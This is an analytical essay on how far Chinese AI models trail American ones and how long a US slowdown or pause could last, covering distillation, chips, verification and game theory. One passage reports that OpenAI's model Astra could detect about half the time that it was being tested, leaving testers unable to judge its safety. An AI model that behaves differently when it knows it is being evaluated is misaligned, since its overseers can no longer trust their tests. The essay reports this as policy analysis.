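Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into an index of AI capabilities. On that index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

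This kind of backward-looking gap measures how long ago American models reached the score that a Chinese model has now. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3.2 model, released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score in April, so V3.2 was about seven and a half months behind. That figure is quite imprecise, because Epoch's margin of error for V3.2 runs from about 141 to 147. American models had passed the bottom of that range at least ten months before V3.2's release and the top less than five months before it.

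A gap can look much smaller in scores than in months. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the best American model when V3.2 came out, scored only 6.5% higher. This helps explain why Stanford's AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" in 2026. Anthropic's top model led by 2.7% that March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, but that percentage doesn't show how many months China needed to catch up.

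NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that leading Chinese models matched American ones released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. A joint US–UK assessment put Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot, about six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Moonshot had claimed that K3 was comparable to the best American models. DeepSeek, by contrast, acknowledged that its V4 model was three to six months behind, as CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes.

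By November 2026 the gap may have been growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimates it at up to nine months, because Chinese companies were finding it harder to rent American chips and copy American models.

All these comparisons date models by public release, which probably understates the US lead. Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. A late-2026 analysis of pacing in the newsletter ChinaTalk adds two months for this. That is its writer's personal estimate, but adding it to Epoch's seven months gives a lead of nine months, which is a reasonable starting point.

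A better measure for judging a slowdown would be how long China will take to reach what American companies have today. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the forward-looking gap and warns that estimating it requires a forecast. Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos model to selected partners in April 2026. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, expects a Chinese equivalent by February 2027, ten months later, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. A co-founder of the Chinese company Zhipu promised one before the end of 2026.

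### How far behind China would be on its own

The observed lead already reflects what Chinese companies gain from American work. ChinaTalk calls this drafting, after cyclists who ride behind the leader to save effort. The best-known form is distillation, but a follower also saves money by waiting. Frontier companies pay heavily for new training data and simulated tasks for models to practise on, and suppliers often sell the same material months later for far less. Followers can also hire people who know a new method, or reconstruct it themselves. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, although little about it was public.

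To estimate how much drafting matters, ChinaTalk relies on the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP's reasoning goes as follows:

1. The top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad.
2. Judging by how capabilities have risen with computing power in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months.
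3. Distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months for China.

That leaves a lead of 6.5 months, close to Epoch's average.

The numbers are at least consistent with one another. A sixteen-fold increase is four doublings, so each doubling of computing power is worth about three and a quarter months. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that distillation helps Chinese companies about as much as quadrupling their chips would. That is two doublings, which again comes to 6.5 months.

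Other estimates of the US advantage in computing power are lower than 16 to 1. A Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, cited by Just Security, found that the US had about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China 14%, or roughly 5 to 1. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* also uses a fivefold advantage. At three and a quarter months per doubling, a ratio of 5 to 1 should produce a lead of about seven and a half months. That is about what Epoch observes, so there would be almost no gap to attribute to distillation. But the two ratios could both be right, because the Federal Reserve counted each country's whole capacity a year earlier, while IFP compares the leading companies.

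It is also uncertain how much time a doubling of computing power is worth. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander assumes that ten times the computing power is worth one to two years. At that rate, a 16-fold advantage would be worth 14 to 29 months, and drafting would have to help China much more than IFP thinks.

IFP's figure for distillation depends partly on experiments DeepSeek ran with its R1 model. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a DeepSeek result of this kind, in which a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it learned from 800,000 examples written by the company's most powerful model. That is a large gain, but DeepSeek owned the stronger model and could see everything it produced. A company copying Claude from outside sees less of its output,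 and is trying to improve a model that is already good.

Specialists disagree about how much distillation helps. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that it gives a model a good start in learning to reason but thinks it is far from the main source of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* examined what Chinese companies had reportedly used Claude for and found the likely benefit "very mixed". IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* notes that training on a stronger model's answers sometimes fails to improve a model. But Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft told the Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation, and ChinaTalk suspects that all forms of drafting together are worth more than 6.5 months. So 6.5 months is a usable middle figure, but the true value could be close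 to zero or much higher.

### The formula

The lead after T months of slowdown is:

L(T) = L0 − T(c − r)

L0 is the US lead when the slowdown starts. The American pace during the slowdown is r and the Chinese pace is c, both as shares of the normal American pace. If American companies work at half pace, r is 0.5. If Chinese companies then improve their models as fast as American ones normally would, c is 1, and China gains half a month on the US every month. The time until the lead is gone, T, equals L0 divided by (c − r).

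| US pace (r) | Chinese pace (c) | Months until a nine-month lead is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Never |
| 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 12 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 18 |

Amodei's limit is the case where c is 1. American companies can then fall nine months behind their normal schedule before China catches up, either by stopping for nine months or by working at half pace for 18. If c is lower, they can fall further behind schedule.

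The formula measures the lead in months of normal American progress, so L doesn't change if both countries slow down equally, even though China then takes longer to catch up. The formula also assumes constant paces, but both would vary, so c and r are best read as averages over the whole slowdown.

A cautious government would keep some of its lead. If it wanted to keep three months, and China continued at full pace, a US slowdown to half pace could last only 12 months instead of 18. Returning to full speed afterwards would stop the lead from shrinking but wouldn't restore what the US had lost.

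### Why China's pace depends on the American pace

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that people who want to slow down should ask what the gap would become if the US did. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from China's own chips, researchers and data, and a part that comes from the US. A slowdown leaves the first part alone and shrinks the second, as Lifland and colleagues also argue. So c falls when r falls.

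ChinaTalk's figures allow a rough estimate of how much a US slowdown would also slow China. Suppose Chinese companies are nine months behind the unreleased American frontier and would be 15.5 months behind without distillation. If American companies stop, Chinese ones can copy their way up to the American level, but to pass it they need their own chips and research, which at the normal pace would take 15.5 months to reach that level. The US lead would therefore last 15.5 months instead of nine, and China would average about 0.58 of its normal pace over that time. If the US worked at half pace, the same reasoning gives a lead of 31 months and a Chinese pace of about 0.79 of normal.

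This calculation may overestimate how long a US slowdown could last before China led, because Chinese companies would keep what they had already copied, and training methods they learned from American companies would still work as they got more chips. It could also underestimate it, because some Chinese progress that seems homegrown depends on American publications and second-hand American data, which would also stop coming. If Beren is right about distillation, the answer is closer to nine months than to 15.5.

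AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. Chinese media paraphrased him as saying that distillation could keep closing the gap but would hardly let ByteDance get ahead. This is some evidence that c would fall as Chinese companies approached an American frontier that had stopped advancing. But the ban also shows that a large Chinese company is preparing to do without American models, which would make c depend less on r in future.

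### Limits on computing power, automated research and releases

How much of its lead the US would lose in a slowdown also depends on what the government restricts. ChinaTalk compares restricting what companies use to build models, such as computing power or automated research, with making companies wait longer to release finished models.

Limiting computing power would shorten the American lead less than people might expect, because each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power. If American companies had to give up half of theirs, their advantage over Chinese companies would drop from 16 to 1 to 8 to 1. By IFP's arithmetic, that would eventually take about three and a quarter months off the 13-month lead that computing power alone should produce. This loss would happen only once, provided American computing power then grew as fast as before. Under a fixed limit,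 the lead would keep shrinking every year, because Chinese companies would keep adding chips.

A deeper cut is harder to judge because the result depends on how much distillation helps China. Suppose American companies gave up three-quarters of their computing power, leaving a ratio of 4 to 1 and a lead of 6.5 months before accounting for distillation. About three months would remain if distillation always closes half the gap, but none would if it always has the same effect as quadrupling China's chips. Distillation probably helps less as the two sides draw level, which favours the three-month estimate. ChinaTalk concludes that restrictions of this kind would erase a good part of the lead but probably not all of it.

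The effect of limiting the use of AI to automate AI research is the hardest to estimate. CFR's piece on DeepSeek V4 suggested that the gap might be widening because American companies were using AI to build their next models faster. Under a ban, they would lose that advantage while Chinese companies could automate their own research, though with weaker models and fewer chips. A ban would also be hard to enforce, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can tell what an engineer has asked a model to do.

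Delaying releases has nearly the opposite effect on the lead. American companies keep improving their models internally, so r stays at 1, but Chinese companies have to learn from older models. Suppose American companies hold every model back for six extra months. The newest model outsiders can copy is then eight months behind the true frontier instead of two. If Chinese companies stay seven months behind whatever they can copy, they fall from nine to 15 months behind the frontier. Customers comparing released products would still see a seven-month gap.

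That benefit runs out after about six months of delay, because Chinese companies could stay within 15.5 months of the frontier on their own. If American companies held their models back for an extra 18 months, their newest product would be 20 months old and Chinese products would be better. The American companies would lose sales well before then, although ChinaTalk doubts that all the lost revenue would go to Chinese competitors.

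Delaying a model's release doesn't prevent it from causing harm inside the company that built it. ChinaTalk doesn't count release delays as pacing, since capabilities would keep growing at the same speed. Delays would do little for campaigners who want time for safety research to catch up, but more for those who worry mainly about criminals misusing public models.

### Chips

These estimates are most open to doubt where they assume that China will stay short of chips. Chinese companies design decent chips. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Huawei's Ascend 910B had a third of the computing performance of Nvidia's H100 at a third of the price. Chinese chips are also catching up in memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can move data in and out of its memory.

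China struggles to make enough AI chips. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that produce the most advanced chips, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. China is also short of the fast memory that AI chips need, and 80,000 Hours reports that Huawei could use Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips in 2026. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a projection that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and campaigns for export controls, but 80,000 Hours gives a similar figure, that the US makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China.

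China's electricity supply wouldn't make up for its shortage of chips. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic, who lists energy first among China's advantages, told a Senate committee that China added more than ten times as much generating capacity as the US in 2024 (Chhabra (2025), *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*). Cheap power helps China run less efficient chips, as Qian acknowledges, but those chips still have to be made.

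Chinese companies therefore depend on American chips, and 80,000 Hours expects these to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Companies get them in three ways:

- They buy them. The US approved sales of Nvidia's H200 in January 2026, though Beijing told its companies to hold off. Chinese firms also bought more than a million graphics cards that fall just under the export limits.
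- They smuggle them. One network peeled off Nvidia's labels, put on those of an invented brand, and moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips.
- They rent them abroad, which is the largest source. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives so that they could train a model on rented servers there.

Governments can restrict all three. After Washington threatened to limit chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. The US Commerce Department has since tightened its rules on renting. Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu has delayed its releases for lack of chips.

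Export decisions could easily matter more than a moderate slowdown. Alexander reproduces IFP projections that in 2026 the US would add 31 times as much computing power as China if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual level, and less than twice as much if the US allowed large sales. If each doubling of the ratio adds three and a quarter months to the US lead, the leads would eventually be about 16, 11 and two and a half months, without accounting for distillation. Anthropic claims that tighter controls and less distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The US could then work at half pace for two to four years before China caught up, even if China worked at full pace.

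National totals also don't show how each country divides its chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that export controls affect a whole industry more than any single training run. Chinese chips are spread across many companies, so if Beijing gathered most of them into one project, that project might have nearly as much computing power as one of its American rivals. A long American slowdown would give Beijing time to do that and Chinese chipmakers time to improve, although Alexander reports that China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chip production. Chinese-made chips are therefore a minor threat to the American lead in a one-year slowdown but would be a serious one if the slowdown lasted ten years.

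### Innovation, theft and safeguards against copying

Chinese companies have made advances of their own, especially in getting more out of each chip. For example, DeepSeek found a way for a model to keep track of long texts using far fewer computing resources. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, according to 80,000 Hours, and more of them are staying there to work. If a slowdown made American companies less exciting to work for, some of those who had left might go home. Qian thinks this would happen too slowly to matter. Of 100 Chinese-origin researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still doing so in 2025.

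ChinaTalk also rejects the idea that a shortage of chips makes Chinese researchers more inventive. It cites Anson Ho of Epoch, who sees little reason to expect companies with few chips to find better methods sooner than companies with many, because researchers find them by running experiments. This argument is good for the present, but it would be weaker during a strict American limit on computing power, because American researchers would then run fewer experiments too.

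Theft could make every number in the table wrong. The formula assumes that China progresses gradually, but a spy who stole the weights of the best American model (the file of numbers that makes it work) could cut the lead to almost nothing overnight. During a halt, the stolen model would stay at the frontier because no American successor would replace it. A government planning a long slowdown would therefore have to protect the weights first. Some safety rules would help, as Alexander points out. California's SB 53, for example, requires the largest developers to report how they secure their unreleased models.

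American companies have begun to make distillation harder. Anthropic found that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect customers who are copying it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that copiers are getting 90–99% less data. Testers working for OpenAI recovered hidden reasoning less than 1% of the time, down from 54%.

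These safeguards may not last. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign addresses, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. In programming, where Chinese companies have copied most heavily, the customer's computer has to carry out many of the model's actions, so a copier can record them even if the reasoning is hidden.

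Supporters of a slowdown largely can't count both safeguards and China's dependence on American models as advantages, though they sometimes do. If the safeguards work, Chinese companies will be further behind when the slowdown starts, so L0 will be larger. But they will also have less American help to lose, so c will fall less. In the example of a complete American stop, the lead would still last about 15.5 months, because that figure already leaves out distillation.

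### What ordinary safety rules would cost

Most of the AI safety laws that American legislators have passed or debated would hardly slow AI companies down. Alexander estimated the cost of those discussed up to the time he wrote, such as SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. They require the largest companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether models could help cause mass casualties, and report the results. He allowed $25 million for the tests, about 0.1% of the $25 billion or more it would take to train a model such as GPT-6. People who worked at AI companies told him that paperwork and delay would bring the total nearer to 1%. He guessed that outside audits and devices for tracking chips might add another 1%.

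This 1–2% is an increase in the cost of training a model, not a loss of progress. Alexander concluded that an American company able to train a model ten times as large as China's best could still train one about 9.8 times as large. At three and a quarter months per doubling, that difference shortens the lead by about three days. Even if the rules doubled the cost of training, far more than he expected, the lead would shrink by about three months. By the same arithmetic, allowing large chip sales to China would shorten it by more than eight months.

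Alexander's estimate doesn't cover a pause. He noted that most people who want one want it in both countries, so he didn't work out what the US would lose by stopping alone. The estimate also leaves out the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei has since proposed, which would delay companies as well as cost them money. If American companies stopped for six months and China kept its full pace, the US would lose six months of its lead, roughly 60 times what Alexander estimated it would lose under the rules he had in mind.

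## When only one company or country stops

Few campaigners want the United States to stop alone and stay stopped. PauseAI wants a treaty among all UN members, and MIRI's draft would bind the US and China on the same day. Scott Alexander's dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI* satirizes critics who overlook this. A supporter keeps proposing that both countries pause, and an opponent keeps replying that China would race ahead while America paused. The opponent misunderstands the proposal but could still be right about the result, because campaigners could win some parts of a global stop much more easily than others.

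A company can pause as soon as its managers decide to. A national law needs a majority in both houses of Congress and usually the president's signature. A treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, plus the consent of a foreign government that American campaigners can't vote out and can't easily protest against. Campaigners who push for all three at once will probably win concessions from companies first and from the Chinese government last, if at all.

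They also tend to welcome partial measures. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, is campaigning for a treaty. But in an interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she supported the US government's crackdown on Anthropic's Fable model, which restrained one American company and no Chinese ones. Supporting both is consistent, but a government could keep taking partial measures and never agree to a treaty.

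### What Washington and Beijing have said

The US government currently rejects even a partial stop. President Trump answered the September calls for pacing by saying "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Freedom Bunker. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that, before President Xi Jinping's visit later that month, Trump said superintelligence would be a big topic but "I want to leave it exactly where it is". He added that China's position was the same.

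House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the US lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. His view counts for more than most because the Speaker largely decides which bills the House votes on. Senator Sanders and Representative Casar disagree and have a bill to ban superintelligence. But a US law can do little about AI labs in China, so if their bill passed without a Chinese equivalent, it would restrict US companies while Chinese ones could continue, as critics fear.

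Xi sounded more cautious than Trump. He said in Washington that the two countries should make sure AI development is "always under human control". MIRI could open a treaty with that statement, but it sets no limit like MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, so a country could endorse it and still develop AI as fast as its chips allowed.

The summit did produce an agreement to hold talks on AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both governments, which say the two countries will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Washington calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while Beijing calls them the AI Dialogue. According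 to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording" but didn't adopt it.

The agreement was less new than it looked, because Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted a protocol, particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Both governments can want that without slowing their own AI development.

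The incident channel also had no starting date. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the White House didn't specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

It is unclear what came of the exchange due by November. Freedom Bunker's article on Amodei's essay of 30 November still described his proposals as binding only American companies, which suggests the two governments had not agreed on a joint limit.

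Even so, the channel is roughly the second stage of the path MIRI imagines, after a joint pledge against cyberattacks and before any negotiation over limits. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963, less than seven weeks before they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. But by then they had been negotiating over nuclear tests for nearly five years, while the US and China have barely begun to discuss limits on AI.

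### Why Chinese commentators see a trap

In September, the *Global Times* asked several Chinese experts about the American debate over slowing AI development. They saw little difference between executives who wanted to slow down and officials who refused to, because both wanted to keep the US ahead of China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Ma Jihua, a telecoms specialist, thought American companies had become nervous as they watched Chinese models improve. He predicted that none would slow down, since each wanted the others to slow down while it kept going. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the warnings a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments hadn't yet bought them an overwhelming advantage.

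A state newspaper chose these experts, so they may not represent what Chinese officials or researchers think in private. The foreign ministry was vaguer, criticising "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" without saying who it meant.

A slowdown that bound only American companies couldn't contain China, so the experts' charge makes sense only if China also had to slow down or the slowdown came with other measures against China. Amodei's September essay gave them reason to suspect both, because he wanted an eventual agreement with authoritarian governments and, in the meantime, tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation. If a joint limit slowed both countries equally, the American lead, measured in months, would grow, while a ceiling on capability would let Chinese companies catch up. Beijing therefore has good reason to distrust "pacing" but less reason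 to distrust a ceiling, provided the ceiling isn't set below what American companies already sell.

### How a warning becomes a reason to race

Campaigners' warnings can also help people who want to go faster. The argument usually runs like this:

1. Very powerful AI could be catastrophic.
2. The catastrophe is more likely if a careless company or a hostile government builds it first.
3. So the careful side must get there first, with as much time to spare as possible.
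4. To gain that time, it should build faster and deny its rivals chips and models.

People who spend years persuading the public of the opening claim may find it used to justify the last one. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the US needed a healthy lead over China, partly so that it could be careful at the critical moment. Amodei is much more in favor of slowing down than Aschenbrenner was, but in his November essay he rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", as quoted in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI.

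This can be a fair use of the warning. A country with a longer lead can slow down for longer without being overtaken, and export controls are one of the few ways to extend a lead. But if nobody intends to use the lead to slow down, the argument becomes a case for racing. A legislator who hears it could ask how many months of lead the speaker would give up for safety, and what would have to happen before they did.

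Anthropic's version is a "race to the top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and competition for staff and customers pushes its rivals to copy them. Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence to do this, so its rivals copy that too. He notes that Amodei accepts a company can set a good example from second place. If so, the need to set an example doesn't justify being first.

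In his essay *The Hopium Wars* (2024), Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argued against the "entente", Amodei's name for a coalition of democracies that would gain a decisive lead in AI and then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they stopped competing. Tegmark argues that winning helps only if the winner can control what it has built. If nobody knows how to control superintelligence, the first company to build it will lose control of it, whatever its nationality. He would have each country impose safety standards on its own companies for its own protection, and compete over AI tools that people can control.

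This objection is decisive for anyone who thinks control is very unlikely. It has less force for someone who thinks a careful developer with a year to spare would probably succeed where a hurried one would probably fail, because on that view a lead improves everybody's odds. Tegmark and the supporters of the entente therefore disagree mainly about how hard AI is to control, and facts about China will not settle that question.

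### Two kinds of race

People who expect China to cheat and people who expect it to cooperate often have different games in mind. Both tables below list the American result first and the Chinese result second, on a scale from 1 (worst for that country) to 4 (best).

In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever the other does:

| | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US stops | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
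| US races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China stops, the US gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by stopping. If China races, the US gets 2 by racing and 1 by stopping. China faces the same payoffs, so both race and each get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had stopped.

In what game theorists call a stag hunt, each country prefers to stop if the other will:

| | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
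| US stops | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| US races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here the US still races if it expects China to race, but would rather stop if it expects China to stop. The only change is that racing alone is now worse for the US than stopping together, which would be true if the winner of a race were fairly likely to lose control of the AGI it built.

Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI, wins" describes a prisoner's dilemma, as does Ma's account of the American companies. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind described something closer to a stag hunt. In January 2026, an interviewer asked him whether he would advocate a pause if every other company and country would pause too, and he said "I think so," according to Shapira in *Special Report*. If Tegmark is right, racing alone is one of the worst outcomes for the racer, and a country that understood this would have no reason to build superintelligence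 even if its rival did.

Leaders' public statements are weak evidence of which game they are in. A government that intends to race still has reason to say it would stop if others did, because saying so might persuade a rival to stop. Accepting inspections is better evidence, because inspections hinder a country that plans to cheat much more than one that plans to comply.

### What verification would change

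In the stag hunt, verification helps mainly by making each side more confident that the other will stop. If the numbers in the table are amounts rather than ranks, the US does better by stopping when it thinks China is more than 50% likely to stop. If being overtaken were much worse than the table assumes, say −5 instead of 1, the US would need to be more than 87.5% sure. Inspectors also catch cheating early, so a country that has stopped loses less before it finds out that the other has not.

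In the prisoner's dilemma, being sure that a rival has stopped doesn't help, because a country gets its highest payoff by racing while its rival stops. Verification therefore has to make cheating unprofitable. If the payoffs are monthly, a country that secretly races while the other stops gets 4 points a month instead of 3. Once the other country finds out and resumes racing, both get 2, so the cheater gets one point a month less than if both had stopped. If inspectors catch the cheating after two months, the cheater is worse off overall once the renewed race has lasted more than two months. The threat of a renewed race fails if the cheater can gain a decisive lead within those first two months, so inspectors have to detect cheating faster than a country could gain that lead.

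*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes how Plan A, a global deal that Alexander supports, would keep track of chips. Chip factories, large buyers and data centres would register with their governments and submit to inspections. Data centres that train AI would publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and be able to prove which code they were running. Eventually, software on the chips would let either China or the US halt the work at any time. Alexander compares this system to how the US regulates addictive medicines such as Xanax, and guesses that it would raise chip prices by a few per cent.

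The power to halt the other side's chips would change the prisoner's dilemma by removing most of the reward for racing in secret. It is also the hardest part to get governments to accept, because each would have to let its main rival shut down its data centres, including some that its companies and perhaps its armed forces depend on. The register would miss chips smuggled before it opened, and better training methods would steadily reduce the number of hidden chips a cheat needed.

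The comparison with medicines rebuts the complaint that such a system would amount to a surveillance state. It is weaker evidence that the system would catch a government that wanted to cheat, because a government, unlike a pharmacy, can use its army to keep inspectors out.

### Alexander's case against stopping first

If a treaty is unlikely, campaigners have to decide what to ask of companies in the meantime. Alexander's *Against SURA* (October 2026) started a long argument about this. SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) quotes the definition, which has three parts. Companies that take the danger seriously must stop even if they expect the race to go on without them. Their employees, including those who work on safety, should quit. Countries that take the danger seriously should ban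 or heavily restrict AI progress whatever other countries do. Alexander says the people he criticises have "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

His alternative, for use if no global pause comes, is Plan C. The Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, summarises it:

1. The careful companies race, and widen their lead over the careless ones as much as they can.
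2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree to pause among themselves.
3. They turn all their attention to making one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last moment before the careless companies catch up.

Alexander's strongest argument starts from his view that a global pause probably won't happen, though he would prefer one and supports campaigning for it. If he is right, much of humanity's chance of avoiding disaster lies in futures without a pause, where the careful companies' lead is extremely valuable. Mowshowitz disagrees with most of the post but accepts this point and calls it its best.

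Suppose a careful company is four months ahead. If it stops for good today, a careless rival catches up in four months and carries on. If it instead continues until just before its models become dangerous, it has four months to study the model that worries it before the rival reaches the same point. Safety researchers would probably learn more from that model than from today's weaker ones. The economist Nicholas Decker (2026) adds in *Three Points About AI Safety* that precautions such as monitoring and delays cost money, so companies need a lead and some market power to afford them. His post carries an advertisement for Mechanize, an AI company that was hiring engineers, but he says his views are independent of his sponsor. His argument is sound enough to consider despite the sponsorship.

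However, Plan C depends on companies stopping just when stopping would cost them most, because a model on the edge of superintelligence would be worth more than anything its owner had ever sold. OpenAI's behaviour in the summer of 2026 was only partly encouraging. It paused its largest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests. But about half the time, the model, Astra, could detect that it was being tested, and its testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether it was safe. OpenAI released it anyway, according to Luisa Rodriguez (2026) in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*.

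Racing for a lead also uses up time that everyone else could have spent on safety. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's extra effort extends its lead by two months but brings dangerous AI four months closer, because its rivals copy what it learns. Safety researchers everywhere lose four months, while one company gets two more months alone with the dangerous model. This helps safety overall only if each of those two months is more useful than two ordinary ones. That might be true, since the dangerous model would exist by then, but Alexander's argument depends on it.

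Buterin objects on moral grounds. He thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way. A plan to win because "we are the good guys" fails this test, since every competitor can adopt it with equal sincerity. He concludes that Plan C is functionally the same as the nationalist plan to beat China. That goes too far, because a race that ended in a pause would be different from one that didn't. But rivals can't tell which kind of race it is until it ends, so they have the same reason to speed up in both cases.

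### Irving's limited pause

Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining the UK's AI Security Institute. He thinks that Alexander chose an easy target. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause with these features:

- A frontier company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller experiments on capabilities too.
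- It defines the pause to suit its own teams and projects, and offers to work with other companies and countries on a stronger definition.
- It moves the affected staff to safety work and products instead of firing them.
- It starts training again if its pause doesn't lead others to pause.

The last feature answers most of Alexander's argument. A company that is three months ahead, stops for six weeks and then resumes still has about half of its lead. Moving staff to products also means the company keeps earning money from its existing models.

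Whether the pause is worthwhile depends mostly on whether rivals would join it. For example, if a two-month trial had a 10% chance of starting a two-year joint pause, it would on average produce about 2.4 months of joint pause and shorten the company's lead by 1.8 months. A month of joint pause and a month of lead aren't equally valuable, and nobody knows whether 10% is close to the real chance. At 1%, the trial would produce an average of about a week of joint pause.

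How rivals would respond to a pause would probably depend on which of the two kinds of race they are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would keep training and welcome the leader's loss of its two months. In a stag hunt, at least some of them would pause too. A limited pause is therefore a way to find out which game the companies are in, at a fairly small sacrifice. The first such pause would be more informative than the fifth.

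Irving also disputes the common assumption that a company that won't stop alone should at least be willing to promise to stop if everyone else does, since the promise doesn't bind it unless the others act. *Open Thread 424*, on Alexander's blog, announced a March 2026 demonstration urging AI companies to commit to stopping research if every other AI company in the world agreed to stop. The organisers left out Google DeepMind because Hassabis had informally agreed in principle. Anthropic had expressed interest, but its policy did not include a commitment. Alexander called the request reasonable but very unlikely to succeed.

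Irving objects that a company has to judge whether its rivals have really stopped before it can keep such a promise. The evidence will be ambiguous, and companies rarely take drastic action on ambiguous evidence about other people's intentions. OpenAI's 2018 charter supports his objection. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. OpenAI still competes with Anthropic and Google, and an outsider would struggle to prove that this breaks the promise. By contrast, OpenAI's safety framework has since 2025 allowed it to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them, according to Rodriguez.

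The same objection applies to Irving's own plan, though less severely. His company also has to decide whether its rivals have followed, and since it will be losing customers while it decides, it will be tempted to conclude that they haven't. But when the evidence is unclear, his company will at least have paused for a while before it gives up, whereas a company that promised to stop if others did will never pause.

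A company could reduce the ambiguity by setting a fixed date and naming the rivals it expects to join. It could announce, for example, that it would train nothing larger than its current model until 1 March, and would extend the pause if three named rivals had by then let the same outside evaluator confirm that they were pausing on matching terms. *Open Thread 443* describes a similar condition in MIRI's plan for a march on Washington, which will go ahead only once 100,000 people have signed up, so that nobody has to march almost alone. Companies could likewise sign a pledge that took effect when the last of them had signed, although competitors promising each other not to train new models would need a government's permission or good antitrust advice.

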